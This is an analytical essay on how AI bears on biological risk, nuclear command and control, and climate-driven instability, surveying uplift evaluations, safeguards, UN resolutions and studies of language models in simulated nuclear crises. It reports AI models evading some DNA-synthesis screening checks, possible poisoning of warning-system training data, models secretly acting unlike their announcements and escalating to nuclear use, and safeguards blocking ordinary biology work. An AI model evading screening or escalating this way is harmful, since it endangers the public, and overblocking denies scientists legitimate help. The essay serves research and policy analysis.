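None of Astra's results reached the Critical marks. In one test, after seeing 5,000 examples, it predicted how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the laboratory results, below OpenAI's mark of 0.60 but above the 0.29 scored by a simple method based on a freely available protein model. Astra could use that protein model's outputs, so the comparison shows what a general system can add to a specialised one.

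Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its reviewers found that the model rarely had new ideas, began with overly optimistic plans and made mistakes that only knowledgeable users noticed. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. In June 2026 Anthropic had said that its CB-2 judgement was much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and it thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such judgements depend on very few people. Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, and two put it on a par with a knowledgeable specialist while one gave it zero.

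Since the lower threshold no longer stops a release, safety depends on who can use the models and for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards obstruct ordinary science. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, but continued to block risky work in virology and toxicology.

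A month later, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. It described five cases, though "could support" leaves open whether anybody intended to make a weapon. These users were scientists, but the three trials published in 2026 tested novices, and none of the trials in the table put experienced biologists in a laboratory. American intelligence agencies also think that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Researchers have therefore measured uplift most carefully among novices, who are the least able to use it.

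### Where the effort goes

There is strong evidence that the overlap of AI and biology is not neglected. At Coefficient Giving, one person leads the grants for both AI safety and biosecurity, and both budgets have grown about fivefold or more since 2024. The organisation also counts a biology test, LAB-Bench, among the successes of its AI safety funding, because evaluators use it to check frontier models before release. National AI safety institutes have adopted similar tests, and Britain is funding its new AI biosecurity laboratory.

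The two research communities work together closely. The paper on the computer-based trial has 19 authors, of whom eight worked at the AI company Scale AI when they did the research and seven were at SecureBio. The funders of the laboratory trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity. General risk organisations are also involved. In January 2026 the global risk programme of the Federation of American Scientists (2026) published a report on AI and biology, with funding from the Future of Life Institute.

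Much of this effort goes into evaluating models. Anthropic lists seven evaluations for biological and chemical risk in its report on Mythos 5.1, and only the crop exercise tests whether the model helps defenders. OpenAI plans to keep or is still considering eight biology tests for Astra's successors, and none of them tests for this. This is partly because such reports exist to describe dangers. Outside the companies, the Hewlett Foundation's grant for AI and biology also pays for research on evaluation.

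The broad defences that Zaremba favours at the OpenAI Foundation are an exception. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants may be another, but its announcement gives only a total, without separating studies of AI from work on detection, protective equipment or vaccines. If most of the money pays for this defensive work, philanthropists may be spending more on defence than on evaluating models for biological risk.

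Public defences have large gaps, at least in the United States. The Belfer Center calls for a central system to screen DNA orders, licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, and better monitoring of wastewater and air across the country, including rural areas. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) points out that the law did not require Anthropic to act as it did in the five cases. She also finds gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research.

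DNA screening is an example of how testing AI models can fail to improve defences. Anthropic has tested whether its models could design DNA orders that pass manufacturers' checks, and found that they can evade some checks but can't reliably produce a working result. The company plans to drop the test because a good score may not mean that the design would work. Even a better test wouldn't improve the checks themselves. Manufacturers have to invest in better ones, and governments have to make them compulsory.

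Public budgets are also much larger. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was ending 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. That is about three times what Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in the first eight months of 2026. The department said the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, a reason unrelated to AI. These gaps and cuts show that important defences are missing or shrinking, but not that the field's turn to AI is the cause.

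### What absorption changes

An AI safety team normally asks how much risk its model adds. Someone responsible for preventing epidemics would ask what reduces the total risk, and might choose differently. Suppose a safeguard on AI models blocks 50% of the risk that AI adds, and a monitoring and rapid response system stops 40% of potential epidemics before they kill 100,000 people. Both percentages are invented, but the starting risks in the table come from the fivefold forecast.

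| Programme | Yearly risk if AI adds nothing | Yearly risk if AI raises it fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30% | 1.50% |
| AI safeguard | 0.30% | 0.90% |
| Monitoring and response | 0.18% | 0.90% |
| Both | 0.18% | 0.54% |

If AI adds nothing to the risk, only monitoring helps. If AI raises the risk fivefold, the two programmes are equally good, and monitoring prevents five times as much risk as it would without AI. Evidence that AI is dangerous is therefore a reason to spend more on public health as well as on safeguards. Monitoring is the safer choice given how uncertain the trial results are, and it would also help against natural epidemics and AI models whose developers apply no safeguards. But a team that judges its work by the risk its own model adds would give monitoring no credit, just as an AI fund would give none to the peace programme that prevents a war.

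Adding a filter to a model is cheaper than running a national monitoring system, which needs permanent staff and public money. A company can also add the filter within months. AI safety researchers may be right to do the part they can afford, as long as someone else does the rest.

Absorption also gives AI companies a large say in biological risk. They choose most of the tests, set the thresholds, grade their own models and decide how many requests to block. They have the best access to the models, and their published reports are unusually detailed, but they lose customers when a safeguard is too strict. They have little reason to study biological dangers that don't involve their products, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

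Biosecurity gains money and attention from its overlap with AI, but part of its funding now depends on a claim about AI that may prove wrong. If better trials keep finding that AI gives little uplift, donors who came because of AI will have a reason to leave, even though the risk that experts put at 0.3% a year even without AI would remain.

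## Who works on AI in nuclear command?

Arms control groups, defence think tanks and a few academics do most of the public work on AI in nuclear command. AI safety organisations took over much of the study of AI and biology, but seem to play only a small part in this work. Diplomats already give the subject plenty of attention. The bigger problems are that outside researchers can't examine the real systems, and that the people who build AI models have little contact with the people who run nuclear forces.

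### Where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars watch for missile launches. Officers check any warning against other intelligence, and planners prepare options for the leader. If the leader orders a strike, secure networks carry the order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

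AI could assist at each stage of nuclear command. A model could learn to tell an attacking missile from a satellite launch or a reflection of sunlight. It could combine images, intercepted messages and troop movements into one account of what a rival is doing. It could draft strike plans, predict how an enemy would respond, or find new routes for messages when part of a network fails. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counts only systems that learn from large datasets as AI in this context, which excludes older automation that follows fixed rules.

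Outsiders know little about how far any nuclear state has gone in using AI for nuclear command. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, quotes two commanders of US nuclear forces in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In October 2024 one said that AI provides "decision advantage". In March 2026 the other called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission because they help staff interpret vast streams of data. Neither remark shows whether AI handles missile warnings.

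Specialists describe AI's current role in nuclear systems differently. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, says only that militaries are "potentially" bringing AI into NC3. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published two months later, Isabelle Williams writes that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, and that armed forces have used many of these applications in Ukraine and Iran.

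### Dangers and claimed benefits

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a leader who wants to respond before it lands has only minutes to decide. Supporters of AI hope that faster analysis will leave more of that time for thought. Suppose a leader has 20 minutes and staff need 10 to assess a warning. If AI cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, the leader has 18 minutes to think instead of 10.

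*Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that critics at a forum in New York warned that AI could instead leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. Both sides could be right about the technology and still disagree about how governments will use it. If rivals also speed up, or commanders start to plan for quicker strikes, the eight minutes saved by AI will disappear. Kimball adds that speed may weaken human oversight of both the plans and the final decision.

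Faulty output is a second danger. RSIS points out that developers have little data to train or test such systems. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers must rely heavily on simulations, and a model that does well in those could fail in a real crisis. Operators under pressure may also trust a model too much because its advice looks more objective than a colleague's. In September 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was false, but he might have found that harder if the warning had come from a more impressive system.

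Better detection could reduce false alarms, but its effect on the risk of a mistaken launch depends on how people respond to the alarms that remain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system produces one serious false alarm a year and leaders have a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching because of it. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 0.01%. If AI prevents nine out of ten false alarms and nobody changes their behaviour, the risk falls to 0.001%. But officers who rarely see a false alarm have good reason to take the next alarm more seriously. If the chance of a launch after each false alarm rises to 1 in 500, the yearly risk becomes 0.02%, twice what it was at the start. Leaders might well refuse to launch on a single warning however good the system was, but the example shows why engineers can't establish that a warning system is safer by measuring its error rate alone.

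Hackers could also teach a model to ignore a particular kind of threat by tampering with its training data, and RSIS warns that nobody might notice until a crisis. States isolate their NC3 systems and keep them secret, which makes them harder to attack but also harder to check. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that many experts, including former military officials, fear corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch.

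AI could also be dangerous without being used in NC3. Nuclear states rely on hidden submarines and mobile launchers to survive a first strike and retaliate. If a government believed that a rival's AI could find its submarines and launchers using satellite images or ocean sensors, it might build more weapons, give local commanders authority to fire, or launch early in a crisis. It might do so even if the rival's AI didn't work. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions wouldn't remove this fear.

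Some governments may see an advantage in giving up control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that a nuclear threat may be more believable if it is backed by an automated system. A leader who can't call off a retaliation doesn't need to persuade anyone of their resolve, but a mistake also becomes much harder to stop.

### Simulated nuclear crises

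Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear strike. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the player whose action it had changed.

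At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. All-out nuclear strikes happened three times. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when the accident rule escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

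Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that fell five points behind lost the game. Players who made concessions would normally lose territory, and they could see this from the results of earlier turns. The game had no separate penalty for killing people. The near-universal use of nuclear weapons may therefore reflect the scoring as much as the models.

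The differences between models are more informative, because all three played by the same rules. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time against the other models, mostly because it held back while they advanced. In games with a fixed final turn, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Tests without deadlines alone would have made it seem far more cautious than it was. But the deadlines came with different crisis scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates.

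*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used real countries and far more questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight American and Chinese models, for a total of 380,560 responses.

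In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Random choice would have given 40%, because two of the five options were nuclear. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never recommended it.

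The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs matched on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This is partly because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. An armed force could choose a more predictable setting, but that wouldn't necessarily make the advice better. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

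Answers also depended on the country being advised. On average, the models made nuclear recommendations 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the rate less, by at most about eight percentage points.

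Payne found nuclear use in 95% of games, whereas Jensen and colleagues found it in under 2% of answers. Part of the gap arises because one study counts whole games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions in each. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. Payne's scoring rules and how each side reacted to the other's moves probably account for much of the rest.

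Neither study tested anything like a real command system. An early-warning model would interpret radar and satellite signals, and could fail in ways that a chatbot's answers to a written scenario would not reveal. A planning tool would have its own instructions, classified documents and staff to check its work. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether officers given the same scenarios would threaten nuclear war less often or be more consistent in their own answers. Payne describes an earlier experiment in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but that game had no nuclear options.

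The studies do bear on a more ordinary use of AI, in which an analyst asks a general-purpose model to assess a crisis and passes the answer up the chain of command. An analyst who asked only once might pass on advice that the model would have contradicted if asked again.

### What governments have promised

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed it. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until all nuclear weapons are gone, and urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. The resolution is not legally binding.

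The General Assembly vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, which were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states. None of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, though the Arms Control Association has collected statements from seven of them supporting human control.

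| State | Vote on 80/23 | Statement on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) |
| Russia | Against | Human judgement plays a decisive role (2026) |
| Britain | Against | Human political control at all times (2022) |
| France | Against | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022) |
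| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) |
| India | Abstained | Decisions remain under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Supports human control and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |
| Israel | Against | None listed |
| North Korea | Against | None listed |

RSIS summarises why states that accept the principle would not vote for the resolution. Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China reasoned similarly. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out dangers beyond NC3 and differences in how states manage their weapons. RSIS thinks the opponents also did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their conduct. The votes are therefore weak evidence that any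 of them intends to let AI launch weapons.

In 2024, China and the United States promised that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported an attack would not break that promise, since a human would have made the decision. The American, British and French statements also cover the information that leads to a decision, but an officer who forwards the AI's report without being able to check it might still satisfy them. According to the Arms Control Association, states have agreed no definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice.

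Diplomacy has continued with little or no input from them. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first the UN has held on military AI as a whole. Non-governmental organisations also attended. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

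### Who does the work, and who pays

The organisations that study AI in nuclear command mostly come from arms control, defence policy and international relations. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, has studied how AI in NC3 affects stability between rivals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, which Jensen and colleagues cite. In India, the Observer Research Foundation examined the resolution's limits in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026).

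| Group | Type | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association | Arms control non-profit | Tracks states' promises and campaigns for limits |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Nuclear and biological security non-profit | Proposes safety reviews of nuclear systems that use AI |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Technology and security think tank | Studies risks to stability and ways to build confidence |
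| SIPRI | Peace research institute | Studies military AI and escalation |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies, with Scale AI | Defence think tank and AI company | Built the benchmark |
| King's College London | University | Payne's simulated crises |
| RSIS and ORF | Asian research institutes | Analyse the UN resolution |

This list is certainly incomplete, and it leaves out any secret military work. But it is long enough to show that people are working on the subject.

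Nobody seems to have published a total for what donors spend on AI in nuclear command. Private funding for all nuclear work is small, and the new nuclear consortium's first grants included no obvious AI project, so the groups in the table probably share a small amount of money. Defence ministries pay for the systems and presumably for tests of them, but outsiders can't see the budgets or the results.

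AI companies take part in this work, though less than in biology. Four of the benchmark paper's seven authors work for Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations and would benefit if armed forces bought more testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made some of the models in both studies, but none of their staff wrote either paper. These companies also supply the military. Jensen and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* report from March 2026 that Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. In biology, a company can monitor how customers use its model and block dangerous requests, but it may see very little when a military uses the model on a classified network.

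There is little evidence that AI safety organisations are involved. Neither study has an author employed by one, and the ERA fellowship dropped its nuclear stream when it narrowed to AI. Some individuals work in both fields. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, for instance, co-wrote two of the earlier studies of language models in war games and a study of how hacking affects nuclear stability. Two papers and a fellowship can't show what the whole AI safety field is doing, but the overlap was much easier to find in biology.

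### Which gap matters most

A lack of attention is the least convincing explanation for what is missing, because the UN General Assembly has passed a resolution, seven nuclear states have made promises, and Nobel laureates held an assembly on AI and nuclear war near Rome in July 2026.

With more money, researchers could add human participants to the simulations, repeat them with newer models, or ask the questions in other languages. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A few grants of the size that the nuclear consortium awards could pay for much of this work, which is cheap by the standards of AI safety, but no grant would let an outside researcher test a real warning system.

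Lack of access is the most serious limit on outside research. Researchers need to know which tasks a state has given to AI, what data the developers used and how operators behave when the system is wrong. Governments have sound reasons to keep much of this secret, since an enemy could use it to plan an attack. Outsiders therefore test public chatbots on invented crises instead. The split between AI safety and the rest of catastrophic-risk research didn't cause this problem, because nuclear secrecy is much older than either field.

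The separation of AI risk from general catastrophic-risk research may have weakened contact between AI and nuclear specialists. Williams writes that the builders of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. Each group knows things the other needs. AI safety researchers study how to detect tampering with a model, how its behaviour changes under pressure and when people trust it too much. Nuclear specialists know which errors would matter and how a crew would react to them. A general field of catastrophic risk would have given some of these people a reason to meet, though its researchers wrote little about nuclear war.

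The Nuclear Threat Initiative's main proposal could improve both access and contact. The organisation wants every nuclear state to hold regular, independent "fail-safe" reviews, in which experts look for ways its weapons could go off by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. A government could give security clearances to a few AI safety researchers and put them on the review team, without publishing anything about the system. It would have to find citizens it trusted who were willing to work in secret. Each state would also still be unable to check the quality of its rivals' reviews.

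## Does climate-driven instability bear on AI risk?

Climate-driven instability could make advanced AI harder to govern, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does. Researchers have good evidence that heat and drought increase violence within poorer countries. They know much less about how climate change affects relations between great powers, and any resulting effect on AI governance is conjecture. Unlike AI's links with biology and nuclear command, its link with climate-driven instability seems to have no specialists.

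The argument is that warming damages harvests and water supplies, and some of the people who lose their livelihoods move away or fight. Governments coping with hunger, refugees and rebellion lose money and authority, and may quarrel more with other countries. Agreements on AI, such as shared safety tests or a joint slowdown, then become harder to reach and keep.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
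| Warming causes crop and water shocks | Strong, though researchers disagree about the likelihood of extremes |
| Shocks cause displacement and conflict | Good for violence within countries, with a dispute over the size of the effect |
| Conflict weakens states | Good, but climate causes only a small part of the conflict |
| Weaker states worsen relations between powers | Mostly conjecture |
| Worse relations reduce the capacity to govern AI | Plausible, but apparently unmeasured |

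### Heat, drought and violence

For the best-known estimate, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, combined 60 studies of climate and violence. They ignored comparisons between countries, because Norway and Nigeria differ in far more than their weather. Instead, they used studies that compare each place with itself at different times. In a simplified form, these studies estimate

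conflict = β × climate + place + year + error

The place term covers whatever stays the same about a location, such as its geography, and the year term covers changes that affect everywhere at once, such as a global recession. β is then the change in conflict that a change in climate causes. Hsiang and colleagues also excluded results that held income constant. If heat leads to fighting by cutting farmers' incomes, a study that holds income constant will wrongly find that heat has little effect.

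For each standard deviation of extra heat or more extreme rainfall, the median estimate was a 14% rise in conflict between groups and a 4% rise in violence between individuals. A standard deviation measures how much a place's climate normally varies. At that rate, a region that normally has 100 clashes between groups a year would have 114 in a year one standard deviation hotter than normal.

Critics thought this figure was too high and too certain. Many of the studies used overlapping African data, so they weren't independent. The sample mixed riots with civil wars and often included only one of the several climate measures a study had tested. When the critics reanalysed civil conflicts alone, with all the main climate measures, the median effect fell to 3.5%, and they could not rule out large effects in either direction. Hsiang and colleagues accused them of five errors. Buhaug and Nordkvelle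 (2014) replied in *Climate and conflict*, admitting a minor coding mistake and some unclear explanations but maintaining that their concerns about the method were valid.

Later evidence has moved the original team's estimate towards the critics'. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) reports a median rise in group conflict of 5% per standard deviation of warming across 47 studies, down from the team's 2013 figure of 10% for temperature alone. The team's projections have fallen even further. In 2013 they expected most inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. At 14% per standard deviation, that would mean 28–56% more group conflict. *Climate change and conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel) now projects a rise of 4.9–9.8% by 2050. The two projections average the studies somewhat differently, but later evidence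 has supported the direction of the effect more than its size.

The clearest explanations of how weather leads to violence involve land and income. In West Africa, low rainfall pushes herders onto farmland, where they clash with farmers. These clashes are less common where herders have more political power. In Mexico, heat had a smaller effect on homicides after the government expanded cash payments to poor families, but the effect returned to its old level within five years.

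### What the experts agreed on

By the late 2010s the dispute had become hard to settle with another review, so Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) tried a different method in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*. They interviewed 11 leading researchers about organised armed conflict within countries, for six to eight hours each, and then brought them together for two days. The group included Burke and Buhaug, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute.

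The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of conflict risk over the past century. On average, they thought it had substantially increased the risk in 5% of conflicts. They put the chance that climate change would substantially increase conflict risk at 13% with about 2 °C of warming and 26% with about 4 °C, though their answers for 4 °C ranged from 10% to 50%. The forecasts assumed that societies would be no richer than they are now, so they could be too high if economies grow.

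Everyone in the group thought that other causes mattered much more. They ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and recent fighting as the most influential, and thought climate had relatively little effect on any of the four. This is a problem for the argument about AI, which depends on climate change weakening states. According to Burke and colleagues, a typical civil war shrinks the economy by 15%, which weakens the state. But climate accounts for little of that damage if it explains only a small share of civil wars.

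In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, the geographer Mike Hulme objects that the study confuses climate with climate change, which is a separate cause. A drought that would have happened without greenhouse gas emissions still counts as an influence of climate, so the 3–20% range does not estimate how much conflict was caused by warming.

Most of the evidence also comes from short spells of unusual weather. The International Growth Centre, which funds research on economic development, calls it a big leap to assume that people respond to decades of warming as they do to one hot year. They might adapt, or repeated shocks might wear them down. Burke and colleagues find that studies covering longer periods tend to show larger effects, so we can't assume people will adapt.

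### From poor countries to great powers

A few rich or powerful countries will largely decide how the world governs advanced AI, and the evidence on climate and conflict applies least to them. Burke and colleagues found that in sub-Saharan Africa from 1989 to 2018, heat had a far smaller effect on conflict in countries with higher incomes. If that pattern holds elsewhere, warming is least likely to cause fighting inside the countries that build the most capable AI systems.

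Instability in poorer countries would therefore have to spread. A war in the Sahel might send refugees to Europe, strengthen parties that oppose international agreements and make governments less interested in an AI treaty. Each step is possible, but Mach and colleagues left wars between countries out of their study because these have different causes. They add that the policies of major powers will affect future conflicts, and that climate change will affect those policies in uncertain ways.

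Climate-driven instability could also reduce AI risk. The experts noted that scarcity sometimes leads people to cooperate so that everyone gets a fair share. Rival governments that had to manage a food crisis together might build habits of cooperation that later helped with AI.

### Extreme warming

The argument is more convincing for extreme warming than for moderate warming. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, led a group of climate and risk researchers who argued that scientists have studied extreme warming too little. Their paper, *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), defines extreme climate change as at least 3 °C of warming by 2100. It cites a study of the four top maize-producing regions, in which the chance of losing more than a tenth of production in a given year is 7% at 2 °C of warming but 86% at 4 °C.

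Kemp and colleagues also estimate that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. This assumes fairly high emissions and rapid population growth. Many of these places are in states that are already fragile. The projection doesn't account for migration, but migration on a large scale would also be a source of instability.

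Food insecurity is probably the most important route from warming to disorder. Jehn and colleagues single out a 2021 review by Richards and colleagues, who organised the literature into feedback loops and identified it as the most concerning pathway. When a harvest fails, for example, prices rise and people riot. The government then becomes less able to distribute food, so hunger gets worse. The review drew on 41 studies of how climate and food affect deaths, conflict and emigration. None could measure the last step, the collapse of a modern society, because there has been no such collapse to study.

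Kemp and colleagues propose researching whether rival great powers with advanced technology could fight "warm wars" over climate damage, shrinking emissions allowances or geoengineering experiments. They offer no estimate, and their article doesn't mention AI by name.

Other researchers think extreme cases already get too much attention. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agree that scientists should study catastrophe, but argue that reports by the UN's climate panel rely too heavily on a scenario with very high emissions. In their published reply, Kemp and colleagues maintained that catastrophic climate risks are neglected. Both sides could be right, since researchers can use an extreme emissions scenario often and still not ask whether it would cause wars or famines.

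Newer work is mixed on how severe climate change will be. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the UN climate panel has narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5–4 °C, which makes the worst outcomes less probable without ruling them out. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) reports that coral reefs have passed their tipping point and may stop functioning within a decade. Losing the reefs would be a disaster for the people who fish there, but it is hard to see how it would affect AI governance.

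### The missing study

A short search in December 2026, with two queries on a large preprint server and one on the open web, found no study that measures whether climate stress weakens AI governance. Three queries could easily miss work in political science journals, or work that uses other terms. But the result is consistent with Jehn and colleagues' much larger map, whose summary of the climate cluster describes papers on conflict, security and international governance, and none on AI.

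The closest match was McAleese's essay on AI timelines. He suggests that climate change could increase tension over resources such as water, and that worse relations would intensify technological competition and raise AI risk. He adds that people suffering badly from climate change might be "desperate to try anything", and so less willing to slow down a risky technology that promised to help. Even if the great powers got on well, a government might therefore rush AI development in the hope of solving its climate problems. McAleese presents no data for either suggestion.

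Other publications discuss climate change and AI together without linking them causally. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) names them as the two processes most able to create or amplify other hazards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats environmental agreements as a model for AI. It credits the success of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, partly to financial help for poorer countries. The LessWrong post *Governing the unprecedented* argues that people draw even such parallels too rarely.

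Research on what holds back AI agreements identifies obstacles other than climate change. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists fears that might stop rivals from working together, namely that joint research could speed up dangerous AI capabilities, help the other side more, reveal secrets or create openings for sabotage. Chatham House, a London think tank, says middle powers worry about losing access to the best AI and so are less willing to accept strict rules. Distrust would make most of these obstacles worse, though, so climate change could still matter if it increased distrust.

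The earlier example of a great-power war gives a rough idea of the possible size of the effect. In that example, the chance of war was 20%, and war raised the chance of an AI catastrophe from 8% to 18%. Suppose warming makes such a war 4.9–9.8% more likely, the increase Burke and colleagues project for group conflict by 2050. The chance of war then rises to about 21–22%, and total AI risk rises by 0.1–0.2 percentage points. Ord put the direct existential risk from climate change at 0.1%, so the indirect effect through AI would be at least as large.

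This calculation applies a figure for riots and civil wars to a very different kind of war. The true increase could be close to zero, or much larger after extreme warming. The result is a reason to study the link, but it doesn't show that the link exists. A commenter on the forum post *Should longtermists focus more on climate resilience* similarly thought that effects on other risks were by far the best reason for people concerned about the distant future to care about climate change, but that the post made strong claims from limited evidence.

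### If AI arrives first

The main objection is that climate change is too slow to affect AI risk. 80,000 Hours thinks human-level AI is plausible within a decade, while many of the worst climate effects would take much longer. The post *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* compares these timelines and concludes, for example, that rising seas from melting Antarctic ice are not an existential risk in the near term.

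The objection is strong. If advanced AI arrives in ten years and ends the period of danger, only wars in those ten years can affect the outcome. A 20% chance of war per century is about 2% per decade. Even if the full increase projected for 2050 applied immediately, it would add at most 0.2 percentage points to the chance of war and 0.02 points to AI risk. This increase in AI risk is a tenth of the earlier figure, and an AI safety programme would need to reduce AI risk only very slightly to match it.

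Sudden harvest failures are a partial exception. At 2 °C of warming, a 7% yearly chance of a large maize loss means roughly even odds of at least one such year in a decade. The present chance is presumably lower because the world has not yet warmed that much, but a failure could still come at any time. Its effects would also be quick, since governments may ban food exports within weeks, and Mach and colleagues warn that such bans can cause instability in other countries. If this happened while governments were negotiating over AI, it might distract them at a critical moment. The damage would probably be temporary, unless AI developers had done something irreversible in the meantime.

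The objection also fails if AI takes much longer than expected. If superintelligence arrived in 2070, governments might have to manage it while billions of people lived in extreme heat. Anyone who gives long timelines a substantial probability should give this possibility some weight.

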